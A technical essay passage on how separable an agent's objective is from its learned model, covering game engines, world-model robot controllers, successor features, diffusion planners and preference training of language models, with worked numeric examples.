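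The models predicted the results of the agents' own behaviour almost perfectly over very short periods, but their errors grew the further ahead they predicted. To test other behaviour, He and colleagues ranked every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and every sequence of four in the other two tasks, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The model's error tended to be larger for less likely sequences, and this pattern seemed to become clearer with more training.

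They also used models saved early in training to evaluate policies that the same agents learned later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, so an early model could assign too low a value to a better policy, and searching deeper with that model wouldn't help to find the policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the predictions there covered only 5 steps instead of 10.

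He and colleagues next tested how well the agents could plan with these models. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. They compared search guided by the trained prior to "free search", which gives every action the same prior.

| Task | Free search with the learned model | Search with the learned model and the trained prior |
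|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but much worse than with the real simulator | Better than the policy alone |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy alone |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy alone |

In Cart Pole, the model's errors along the paths that each search explored were smaller when the search used the trained prior. The prior saves time by pointing to promising actions and also keeps the search where the model is accurate.

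This makes it hard to give MuZero a new goal. If the goal calls for unfamiliar actions, a search guided by the old prior will rarely try them. Removing the prior would let the search try them, but it would then rely on poor predictions of what they do. This is an inference, since He and colleagues didn't change the goal in their experiments, but it fits the LoCA results, in which MuZero adapted only partly to a change in reward.

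Their tasks were small, and removing the value network made the search weaker than MuZero's normal search. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero planned as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the real rules, even in the ten-second searches mentioned earlier. But those searches used the trained prior and the original goal. A learned model can evidently be excellent for the lines of play that its prior rates as likely, but this result is little evidence of how good it is for other lines.

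### Leela's draws and contempt

Some engines let users change part of the objective without retraining. Leela's network originally predicted a single number, the expected score. Since 2019 it has given separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. With a draw worth $d$, the value of a position is

$$V=p_{\text{win}}+d\,p_{\text{draw}}-p_{\text{loss}}.$$

The announcement of Leela's version 0.30, Lc0 (2023), describes a setting called DrawScore, which changes $d$ from White's point of view. A value of 0 gives ordinary chess scoring, and −1 gives the scoring for Armageddon, a format in which White loses if the game is drawn.

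| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if $d=0$ | Value if $d=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Sharp | 45% | 20% | 35% | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The quiet move is better in ordinary chess and the sharp move is better in Armageddon. The engine can choose the better move under either set of rules because its network outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. If the network had output only the expected scores of 0.20 and 0.10, there would have been no way to calculate the Armageddon values from them.

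An earlier version of this setting, from 2020, disappointed the developers. It had little effect on Leela's choice of openings, and its Armageddon results suffered because White has only a slim chance of beating another strong engine from the starting position. In a separate test, the developers trained a network entirely on Armageddon games. A match between that network and an ordinary one with DrawScore set to −1 would come close to the separability test.

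Leela's contempt setting specifies how much stronger one player is than the other, in Elo points. The search uses this difference to adjust the probabilities of a win, draw and loss. This changes a prediction about the game, whereas DrawScore changes what the results are worth. Either change can make Leela take more risks, so an observer who saw only the moves might not be able to tell which setting had changed.

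The developers warn that the new settings don't affect the network's policy, and they recommend searching at least 10,000 positions to get the intended result. This fits the move-selection formula, since the search must examine many positions to overcome a prior that the network learned for evenly matched players and ordinary scoring.

Contempt can also help when Leela starts the game with a piece missing. The developers report that it played reasonably without a knight, and even without both a rook and a knight, but poorly when they removed bishops that would otherwise have been blocked in. These informal tests suggest that adjusting the predicted results can't fully make up for a network's inexperience with unusual positions.

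### KataGo's score and handicap settings

Most self-play Go programs are trained only to win, so they may give away points when they are far ahead. KataGo's network also predicts which player will own each location on the board and assigns a probability to each of 842 possible final score differences.

These extra predictions show that a more adaptable agent doesn't always need more training. When Wu removed the score and ownership targets, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. According to Wu, a single result gives the network little help in finding its mistake, while the ownership targets show which part of the board it misjudged. Millidge's argument about extra training concerns information that doesn't help with the current goal, but the score in Go determines who wins.

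KataGo's search adds a reward for points to its reward for winning. In Wu's original version, the score part of the reward is

$$u_{\text{score}}(x)=c_{\text{score}}\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right),$$

where $x$ is the final score difference, $b$ is the width of the board and $c_{\text{score}}$ sets the importance of the score. Before each search, KataGo sets $x_0$ to the score it currently expects. The curve flattens at both ends, so the engine has little incentive to gamble on an enormous win.

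Suppose KataGo predicts an even game on a 19×19 board and must choose between two moves, with $c_{\text{score}}=0.5$. The safe move wins by 1.5 points. The gamble wins by 40 points 80% of the time and loses by 1.5 points otherwise. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the safe move has a total value of about 1.03 and the gamble about 0.88. If we remove the reward for winning and keep the reward for points, the values become 0.03 and 0.28, so the gamble is better.

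Users can change these weights without retraining KataGo, through settings shown in its example file, *gtp_example.cfg*. The defaults are 1.0 for winning and losing, and 0.10 and 0.30 for two score terms. The network that Wu describes does not take the weights as inputs, so its policy prior stays the same when they change, as Leela's does when someone changes DrawScore.

KataGo's network does take some other settings as inputs. One is komi, the points the second player receives as compensation for moving second. If KataGo moves first and komi is raised by 10, it has to finish 10 points further ahead on the board to win. Wu used a komi close to 7 in most training games but drew it from a much wider range in 5% of them, and also varied the board size and some of the rules. The network can therefore adjust both its value estimates and its prior, like a goal-conditioned policy, for targets within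 the range of komi used in training.

KataGo handles differences in strength in a similar way. In the forum thread *KataGo new run* (2020), its developer explains that some training games gave one side a smaller search than the other. The network received an input indicating which side was stronger, and both sides still tried to play their best. Users can later supply this input even if both sides search equally, which changes the network's policy as well as its predictions of the score and the winner. Leela's contempt setting has a similar purpose but adjusts only the predicted results.

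### What the settings can't reach

All the adjustable payoffs depend on results that the network already predicts. If the network gives each possible result $o$ a probability $p(o\mid s)$, we can calculate a value for any new payoffs $R'$ over those results:

$$V'(s)=\sum_o p(o\mid s)\,R'(o).$$

Leela's goal can depend on only three results, a win, a draw or a loss. Doubling all three payoffs or adding the same amount to each doesn't change how the results compare, so as long as a win is better than a loss, the goal can vary only in how good a draw is relative to them. KataGo predicts the score, which allows many more goals, such as winning by at least 20 points or keeping a loss as small as possible.

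Neither set of results covers a goal such as finishing a chess game with as many pawns as possible. Leela's search could count the pawns in the positions it reaches, but its network does not estimate how many will survive after that. Someone would have to train a new output to do so, and the network might not have kept all the information that output would need.

Even when the network predicts the right result, its probabilities depend on the players behaving as they did in training. A programmer might want KataGo to own the top left corner, regardless of who wins. The ownership predictions immediately provide a value for this goal. But a player who cared only about the corner would sacrifice stones elsewhere to get it, so its real chances could be better than KataGo predicts. The successor representation has the same weakness. KataGo's search could find some of these sacrifices, but its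 prior would still favour moves that win games. To get a prior and predictions that suit the new goal, developers would have to include that goal in training, as Wu did with different values of komi.

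## Control systems that keep the reward outside the learned model

The engines in the previous section search with networks that learned from the old payoffs. Engineers who build robot controllers can avoid this by training a world model only to predict what happens next, and supplying the goal afterwards. The controller then usually acts by model-predictive control, making a new short plan after every action or every few actions.

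### Planning toward a picture

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a controller of this kind for simulated tasks, such as steering a ball through a maze or pushing a T-shaped block into position. Its world model consists mainly of an encoder and a predictor. The encoder, which other researchers had already trained on ordinary images, turns a camera image into an array of numbers $z$. The predictor learns from recorded movements to calculate the next array from recent arrays and actions. The encoder stays frozen, and the predictor is trained to minimize its prediction error, so training uses no reward at any stage.

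The user specifies the goal with an image of how the scene should look. The controller then does the following:

1. It encodes the current image as $z_0$ and the goal image as $z_g$.
2. It draws a set of random action sequences, each $T$ steps long, from a bell-shaped distribution.
3. It uses the predictor to work out where each sequence would lead, one step at a time, ending at $\hat z_T$.
4. It gives each sequence the cost $\lVert \hat z_T - z_g\rVert^2$, the squared distance from the goal.
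5. It shifts the distribution toward the cheapest sequences and draws again, for a fixed number of rounds.
6. It carries out the first few actions of the final plan, takes a new image and returns to step 1.

Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method. A new goal image changes only $z_g$, so this is an explicit planner with a separable objective, at least for goals that an image can express.

Zhou and colleagues tested it on 50 random pairs of starting positions and goals in each of four tasks. They compared it with two well-known world models, which they trained on the same data without rewards.

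| World model | Maze | Two rooms with a door | Arm pose | Pushing the T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

TD-MPC2 normally uses rewards to learn which features of an image matter, and Zhou and colleagues attribute its failure to the lack of rewards. The zeros therefore reflect how TD-MPC2 learns, not how well an agent it trained on one reward would perform on another.

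The controller's success in the two-room task fell from 96% to 74% when it carried out its whole first plan instead of looking again and replanning every few actions. Planning was also slow, taking 53 seconds on one graphics card for ten rounds of 100 sequences each.

A model trained without rewards can still depend on someone's past goals, because those goals can shape its training data. Zhou and colleagues used entirely random movements for the maze, but for the T they replayed expert demonstrations with added noise, so the data contained many useful pushes. Success at pushing the T also depended on the amount of data, rising from 8% with 200 recorded sequences to 92% with 18,500. A model trained on four block shapes and tested on two others succeeded only 34% of the time.

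### The same method on a real robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), researchers at Meta applied this method to real robot arms. They trained an encoder on a large video collection, froze it, then trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video. The robot video included failed attempts, and they gave the predictor no information about the robot's task or whether it succeeded.

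They tested the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a goal-conditioned policy that had learned by imitation to choose actions from the current image and a goal image. Octo's planning is therefore amortized. The table shows average success over 20 trials of each task.

| Task | Planner with world model | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
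| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The planner and Octo both accept a new goal image without retraining, so they differ in how competently they pursue it. Octo also had a different design and training data, so the planner's advantage can't all be attributed to planning.

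The planner took 16 seconds to choose each action. Picking up and placing an object took up to 18 actions, or nearly five minutes of planning. Planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action and never completed the pick-and-place task.

The researchers also supplied part of the plan. For pick-and-place, they gave the robot two intermediate images, one with the object in the gripper and one with the object near its destination. Without these images, the planner would have had to look much further ahead. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model had to infer from the picture which way each command would move the arm.

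### Updating the predictions while the goal stays fixed

If the goal and the world model are separate, engineers should be able to correct the model without changing the goal. Two systems from 2026 make such corrections while a robot is working. Both use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that predicts encoded images instead of pixels.

In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) compare each predicted result with the next camera image. They use the error to make one small adjustment to the model, and the controller plans its next action with the updated model. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, success rose from 53% to 66%, and to 79% when they adjusted the first layers of the predictor instead of the last. In a separate timing test, the adjustment added only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning. The adjustment helped much less when they coloured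 a block or its fixed marker red, probably because the model used colour to tell the two apart.

AdaJEPA's separation of goal and model isn't quite complete. By default it also adjusts the last part of the encoder, which processes both the current image and the goal image, so the numbers that represent the goal can change even though the goal image stays the same.

In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) freeze the encoder and replace the goal image with a small network called a reward head. Before deployment, they train the head to predict a task score from an encoded image, then freeze it. Only the predictor continues to learn. The controller chooses the actions whose predicted results get the highest total score from the head.

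Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight changes in dynamics, such as commands that moved an arm in a rotated direction or took effect late. On a scale from 0 to 1, the frozen model averaged 0.267. With continued learning, the best scores reached over 500 episodes averaged 0.678, and scores over the whole period averaged 0.571. They also gave a trained policy the same 500 episodes and let it learn from the true reward. The policy did worse than their system on all eight changes, even though their system received no reward during the test. In one run, the policy never found the doorway between two rooms.

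The reward head comes close to Carlsmith's "goal slot". It has about 115,000 weights, based on its published dimensions, and an engineer could replace it by training a new head on images labelled with a new score. But Zhang and colleagues changed only the dynamics, and they say the system isn't designed for changes in reward. A new head would work only if the frozen encoder had kept the information that the new score depends on.

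### Prediction errors that change the goal

A controller can have the right goal image and still aim for something else. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models*, divide the prediction error for an action into an offset $b$, which is the same for every action, and a part $d(a)$ that depends on the action. If $z^+(a)$ is the true result, the planner's cost is the size of

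$$\hat z(a)-z_g \;=\; z^+(a)+d(a)-(z_g-b).$$

The planner therefore behaves as though its goal were $z_g-b$. Suppose a model predicts that every push will leave a block 2 centimetres further right than it does, and the goal is the 10-centimetre mark. The planner picks a push that it predicts will leave the block at 10, so the block stops at 8. The controller then measures the block's position as 8, but each new plan can repeat the error.

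In the block-pushing tests, this offset made up between 43% and 79% of the error, depending on the block's shape. Niu and colleagues also found that most of AdaJEPA's benefit came from correcting this offset. When they added only the average shift from AdaJEPA's updates to the frozen model's predictions, they recovered 91% of the improvement on the two shapes they studied.

Part of the offset was specific to each episode, so carrying a correction into the next episode could do harm. Niu and colleagues combined a correction that resets after every episode with a second one that accumulates slowly. With the same planner, the average success rate over seven shapes was 39% for the frozen model, 58% for JEPA-TTT, 65% for AdaJEPA and 78% for the combined method.

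Planning also selects for errors in the model's scores. If 800 plans are equally good and each score includes an independent random error, the plan with the best score will look, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. With 100 plans, the overestimate is about 2.5 standard deviations, so a wider search can be more misleading if the model doesn't improve. Errors in a learned world model aren't independent, but the planner still tends to pick plans that the model rates too highly.

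Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, point out that AdaJEPA learns only from the actions it takes. Its predictions for those actions can become accurate while it remains wrong about the actions that would reach the goal. They add the planner's own cost to the loss used for updating the world model:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{prediction}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{goal}}.$$

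The second term makes the model predict that candidate plans will end closer to the goal. This deliberate optimism makes the robot more likely to try those plans, and the first term corrects the model if they fail. Updating only the predictor this way raised success by an average of 13.5 percentage points over the frozen model, compared with 6.9 for AdaJEPA's method. However, both methods did worse than the frozen model in a two-room navigation task with corrupted images.

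This gives up some of the separation for better performance, because the current goal now influences the world model. Mete and colleagues restore the original weights after each task. Otherwise, the agent would start the next task with a model whose predictions were too optimistic about the previous goal.

### What lies beyond the planning horizon

A model's predictions get worse the further ahead they go, because each step builds on the errors of the last. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Controllers therefore plan only a short way ahead, and they need a measure of how good a plan's final state is.

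The distance between encoded images can be a poor measure of how far an agent is from its goal. Suppose the goal is just on the other side of a wall from the agent, and the only door is ten steps away. The agent already looks close to the goal, and walking to the door would make it look further away. A controller that plans five steps ahead may stay by the wall indefinitely.

Hauri and colleagues try to fix this by training the encoder so that distances reflect travel time. They measure travel time as commute time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one state to another and back. The squared distance between two encodings is approximately proportional to this number. Walking to the door then reduces the distance to the goal even before the goal is within the agent's planning range. On several tasks, their model matched or outperformed an earlier reward-free model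 with twice as many parameters. The distance applies to any pair of states, so it remains valid when the goal changes, but it covers only goals that consist of reaching a state.

For other goals, controllers often add a learned value function at the end of the plan and maximize

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^H V(s_H).$$

The hybrid agent in the corridor had the same problem. If an engineer replaces $R$, $V$ still estimates the old rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a horizon of 25 steps, $V$ has a weight of 78%, and the controller would have to plan 459 steps ahead to bring this below 1%. The engineer therefore needs values for the new reward as well.

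### Successor features

An agent can calculate those values quickly from stored predictions that it can reuse for many different rewards. The successor representation, described earlier, stores predictions of how often the agent will visit each state. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the idea to environments with too many states to list.

Suppose each step produces a list of measurable features $\phi$, such as the number of apples and berries picked, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r=\mathbf w\cdot\phi$. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$ is

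$$Q^\pi_{\mathbf w}(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf w\cdot\phi_t\right]=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi_t\right]=\mathbf w\cdot\psi^\pi(s,a).$$

The weights factor out of the sum because they are the same at every step. The remaining term, $\psi^\pi$, contains the successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. These depend on the policy but not on the weights, so an agent can learn them once and multiply them by any new weights.

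Suppose a robot has learned two policies, one for picking apples and one for picking berries. From its starting position, the apple policy collects a discounted total of 10 apples and 1 berry, and the berry policy collects 2 apples and 9 berries. A third policy, which picks whatever is nearest, would collect 7 of each, but the robot never learned it.

| Value of an apple | Value of a berry | Apple policy | Berry policy | Nearest fruit (not learned) |
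|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 13 | 29 | 28 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 14 |

When berries become worth three times as much as apples, the robot recomputes each policy's value with two multiplications and an addition, then switches to berries without planning or training again.

In the last row, where the fruits are worth the same, both stored policies score 11, and the robot cannot tell from the stored numbers that 14 is possible. It might score more than 11 by choosing, at every step, the action with the highest value under any stored policy. This method is called generalized policy improvement. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) gives the guarantee that the result is at least as good as the best stored policy from every state, but the robot has no guarantee of reaching 14. The agent does best when it has already learned a task similar to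 the new one.

The features also limit which rewards the weights can express. No choice of weights for apples and berries can reward the robot for returning home before dark. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees hold even when the features can't express a reward exactly. For example, if the closest weighted sum is wrong by at most 0.1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, the calculated value of any stored policy is wrong by at most $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$. A small mismatch therefore causes a limited error, but the features may contain nothing useful for rewarding the trip home.

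### Forward-backward representations

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed a method in 2021 that learns the features and a whole family of policies together. It numbers the policies by a vector $z$ and trains two networks, $F$ and $B$, so that the discounted future visits to a state $s'$ are approximately

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s'),$$

where $\rho(s')$ is how common the state is in the training data. The forward network $F$ describes where the agent is going, and the backward network $B$ describes the places it might arrive. Multiplying the visits by a reward $r$ and adding them up gives

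$$Q(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top z_r,\qquad z_r=\mathbb E_{s'\sim\rho}\big[r(s')\,B(s')\big].$$

During training, each policy $\pi_z$ learns to choose the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. To pursue a new reward, the agent averages $r(s')B(s')$ over stored states to get $z_r$, then follows $\pi_{z_r}$. In the fruit example, it could have a separate policy for equal weights instead of relying on the apple and berry policies.

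The agent must learn a policy for every $z$ during training, before it is given a reward. It also has to compress every reward into a vector of fixed length. Like the planner whose model merged the red and blue rooms, the agent can't distinguish two goals that differ only in something $B$ leaves out.

Researchers have since applied the method to humanoids. Meta's Motivo, released in late 2024, controls a simulated human body. A user can give it a reward function, a pose to reach or a movement to copy, and it responds without further training. Agents trained for a single task generally scored higher than Motivo. BFM-Zero, a 2025 system, uses the same approach on a real robot, the Unitree G1. Both systems use recordings of human movement to keep their behaviour natural. This makes the policies more useful for ordinary tasks but probably less useful for a reward that requires moving in a way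 no person does.

### Steering a learned distribution of plans

Diffusion models, best known for generating pictures, start with random noise and remove it gradually. In 2022, Michael Janner, Yilun Du and colleagues trained one on whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. Their planner, Diffuser, generates all the steps of a plan together instead of predicting them one after another.

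Without further guidance, the plans resemble those in the training data. To pursue a goal, the planner uses a score $J(\tau)$ for each trajectory $\tau$ and, at each step of removing noise, nudges the trajectory in the direction that increases the score. The resulting plans come approximately from the distribution

$$\tilde p(\tau)\propto p(\tau)\,e^{J(\tau)}.$$

The learned distribution $p$ describes what trajectories are normally like, and $J$ is the replaceable objective. Some goals, such as ending at a particular place, need no score, because the planner can fix the last state and fill in the rest. For rewards in general, Janner and colleagues trained a second network to estimate $J$ from partly noisy trajectories. A new reward may therefore require a new second network, while the trajectory model stays the same.

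Suppose a robot's training data contain route A 90% of the time, route B almost 10% of the time and route C once in a million. If a new objective gives B a score of 3 and the others 0, the planner chooses B about 69% of the time, since B's weight is $0.1\times e^3\approx2.0$ and A's is 0.9. If the objective gives C the score of 3 instead, the planner chooses C about once in 50,000 attempts. C needs a score of nearly 14 to become as likely as A. The policy prior in a game engine has a similar effect, but a tree search can gradually overcome it with more simulations.

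An engineer could multiply the score to make C more likely, but the model has seen almost no examples of C and may be wrong about what it involves. A strong score can then push the plan toward an impossible trajectory, such as one that passes through a wall. Because the model generates states and actions together, no separate predictor checks whether the actions would lead to those states. Zhou and colleagues saw a related failure in a diffusion model that generates a video of a task from a written instruction. The images looked realistic, but objects sometimes jumped impossibly between frames.

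### LeCun's cost module

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote DINO-WM and AdaJEPA, set out a general design for such systems in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). An encoder estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts the results of actions, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The cost comes from a separate module with two parts. The intrinsic cost, comparable to pain or hunger, is a function that the agent can't change by learning. The critic is a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost. Another module, the configurator, adjusts the rest of the system for each task.

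The intrinsic cost is an objective that an engineer can replace but the agent can't alter. The critic is a value function, so if an engineer replaced the intrinsic cost, the system would have to retrain the critic using predictions from its world model, unless the actor could plan far enough ahead to do without it.

LeCun also proposes that the system train a policy network on the actions it finds by searching, so that it can later produce them without a search. This is amortized planning, so the resulting policy fails the separability test, although a goal-conditioned policy like Octo would keep some flexibility.

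When the goal changes, the system as a whole loses less than the policy does, because it still has the world model and the cost module. It can return to searching and train a new policy on the results. Retargeting takes computation but no new experience, provided that the world model covers what the new goal needs. But the system could keep using the old fast policy after the goal has changed, so something must detect that the policy is out of date. LeCun's design would leave this to the configurator, but the proposal leaves largely unspecified how the configurator works.

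*V-JEPA 2* suggests an intermediate arrangement in which a policy trained inside the world model gives the planner its first guess. This would save time, but the policy's old goal could then affect the search. Suppose the cross-entropy method keeps the best 10% of its samples in each round, and the cost falls steadily in one direction. The first round moves the average action by about 1.75 standard deviations and shrinks the spread to about 41% of its original size. Each later round moves the average less, so all the rounds together move it only about 3 of the original standard deviations. If the best action for the new goal is further than that from the old policy's suggestion, the planner will stop short of it. Engineers can prevent this by starting with a wider spread or shrinking it less, but the planner then needs more samples, which uses up some of the time the policy was meant to save.

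## Language models: objectives trained in, and the cost of changing them

Unlike the controllers in the previous section, which receive their goal after training, chatbots get theirs largely during training. Developers take a network that has learned to predict text, reward it for good answers, and adjust its weights until it usually gives them. The finished chatbot generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from its learned probabilities, without using the reward.

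### The formula behind preference training

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. People compare pairs of answers from a starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, with higher scores for the answers people preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximize

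$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as $\pi$ departs from the starting model. It keeps the model near answers that the reward model can score accurately and stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

We can find the best possible $\pi$ exactly. For a single prompt, the two terms combine into

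$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, but it doesn't sum to 1. Let $Z$ be its sum, and divide by it to get

$$\pi^\star(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to maximize is then $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^\star$, so the optimum is $\pi^\star$, the old probabilities times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to 1. The distribution of Diffuser's guided plans has the same form.

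Suppose a user asks a chatbot to confirm a calculation that contains a mistake. The starting model agrees with the user 80% of the time and corrects the mistake the other 20%. The reward is 2 for correcting and 0 for agreeing, and $\beta=1$.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Starting probability × $e^{r}$ | Trained probability | Log-ratio, $\log(\pi^\star/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
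| Agree | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.82 |
| Correct | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.65 | 1.18 |

The log-ratios differ by exactly 2, like the rewards. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt (0.82 here), so someone with both models can recover the reward up to a constant for each prompt. They can't recover the constant, because rewards of 5 and 7 would have produced the same trained model.

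Suppose the developers reverse the reward, so that agreeing earns 2 and correcting earns 0. The trained model still corrects the user 65% of the time and earns 0.70 on average. A model trained for the new reward from the start would agree 97% of the time and earn 1.93, so the trained model fails the separability test. But if the developers kept the starting model, they could get the 97% policy without training, by subtracting the log-ratio from the starting model's log-probabilities instead of adding it. They could also strengthen or weaken the old reward by adding a larger or smaller multiple of the log-ratio. They couldn't give the model an unrelated goal this way, because the log-ratio doesn't contain the reward for that goal.

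The formula also makes every fine-tuned model look like a reward maximizer, because the model is optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ even if its training data were random. Armstrong and Mindermann built a reward from a policy in much the same way. The log-ratio measures how training changed the model's behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the network represents a goal.

### Training without a separate reward model

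Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to skip the reward model. The probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends, in their model of preferences, only on the difference between the two rewards, so the unknown constant cancels. They could therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

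Here $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ converts a difference into a probability. In the example, the difference of 2 means that 88% of people prefer the correction. The method, called direct preference optimization, did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue, in models with up to 6 billion parameters. It leaves no reward model that a developer could edit. Changing the objective requires new comparisons and more training.

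Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the log-ratio as a reward with an explicit reward model, which adds a small scoring layer to the same kind of network. The log-ratio was usually less accurate than the explicit model when they paraphrased or translated the answers, though as good or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. They trace the weakness to the log-ratio's dependence on particular tokens. Training can raise the log-ratio of one answer and leave that of another with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. The reward that preference training puts into a policy therefore depends partly on wording.

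A model can also rank answers well without being able to generate good ones. Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The valid route had the higher log-ratio in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model never generated a valid route. This can happen because, under the formula with $\beta=1$, a reward advantage of 1 makes an answer at most $e\approx2.7$ times as probable, so an answer with a starting probability of one in a million stays very rare.

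### Steering a large model with two small ones

The log-ratio from one pair of models can also steer a third. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a logit, or unnormalized log-probability, for every token in its vocabulary. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, take a small model from before and after fine-tuning and add the difference to the logits of a large model that has had no fine-tuning:

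$$s_{\text{steered}}=s_{\text{large}}+\big(s_{\text{small, tuned}}-s_{\text{small, untuned}}\big).$$

The small pair supplies the reward and the large model supplies the starting probabilities. An engineer can replace the small pair and keep the large model frozen, so the objective is again a separate component. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) reports that the same kind of arithmetic can adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without more training.

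Liu and colleagues used pairs of 7-billion-parameter models to steer Llama 2 models with 70 billion parameters. For the Python test, they used a pair specialized in code.

| Test | Small model, tuned | Large model, untuned | Large model, steered | Large model, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following open-ended instructions | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
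| School mathematics | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Python functions | 68.9% | 62.0% | 70.7% | 89.2% |

Steering closed 97% of the gap to direct tuning in following instructions, but only 53% in mathematics and 32% in Python. The large model took on nearly all of the manner of a helpful assistant but only some of the skills. This may be because direct tuning teaches the large model things that a small model can't learn, or because the arithmetic is only approximate. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025), which uses a similar adjustment to imitate a model trained on different data, points out that the adjustment can be exact only if the difference between the two large models' logits is a multiple of the difference between the small models' logits.

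The small models needn't come from the same developer as the large one. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), two OLMo 2 models with 1 billion parameters each steered Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which then consistently outperformed both Llama on its own and the small tuned model. So some of what fine-tuning adds must be fairly independent of the network that learned it.

### Choosing among samples

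A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and put the objective in a separate reward model. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the language model writes $N$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Replacing the reward model immediately changes how the answer is chosen. But the reward model can only choose among the answers the language model proposes, so the method has the same limit as the hospital planner.

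If a good answer has probability $p$, the chance that at least one of the $N$ samples contains it is $1-(1-p)^N$. With 100 samples, this chance is 63% if $p$ is 1% and 0.01% if $p$ is one in a million. Steering can do better with such unlikely answers because it changes their probabilities. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on mathematics solutions that put four hash symbols before the final answer. More than 99.7% of the steered models' solutions used this format, which only the small model had learned.

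Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how the language model's proposals limit any method that samples answers and scores them. Let $C$ measure how poorly the language model covers the good answers. If there is a single best answer with probability $p$, then $C=1/p$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical error. In the worst case, the chosen answer falls short of the best by at least

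$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

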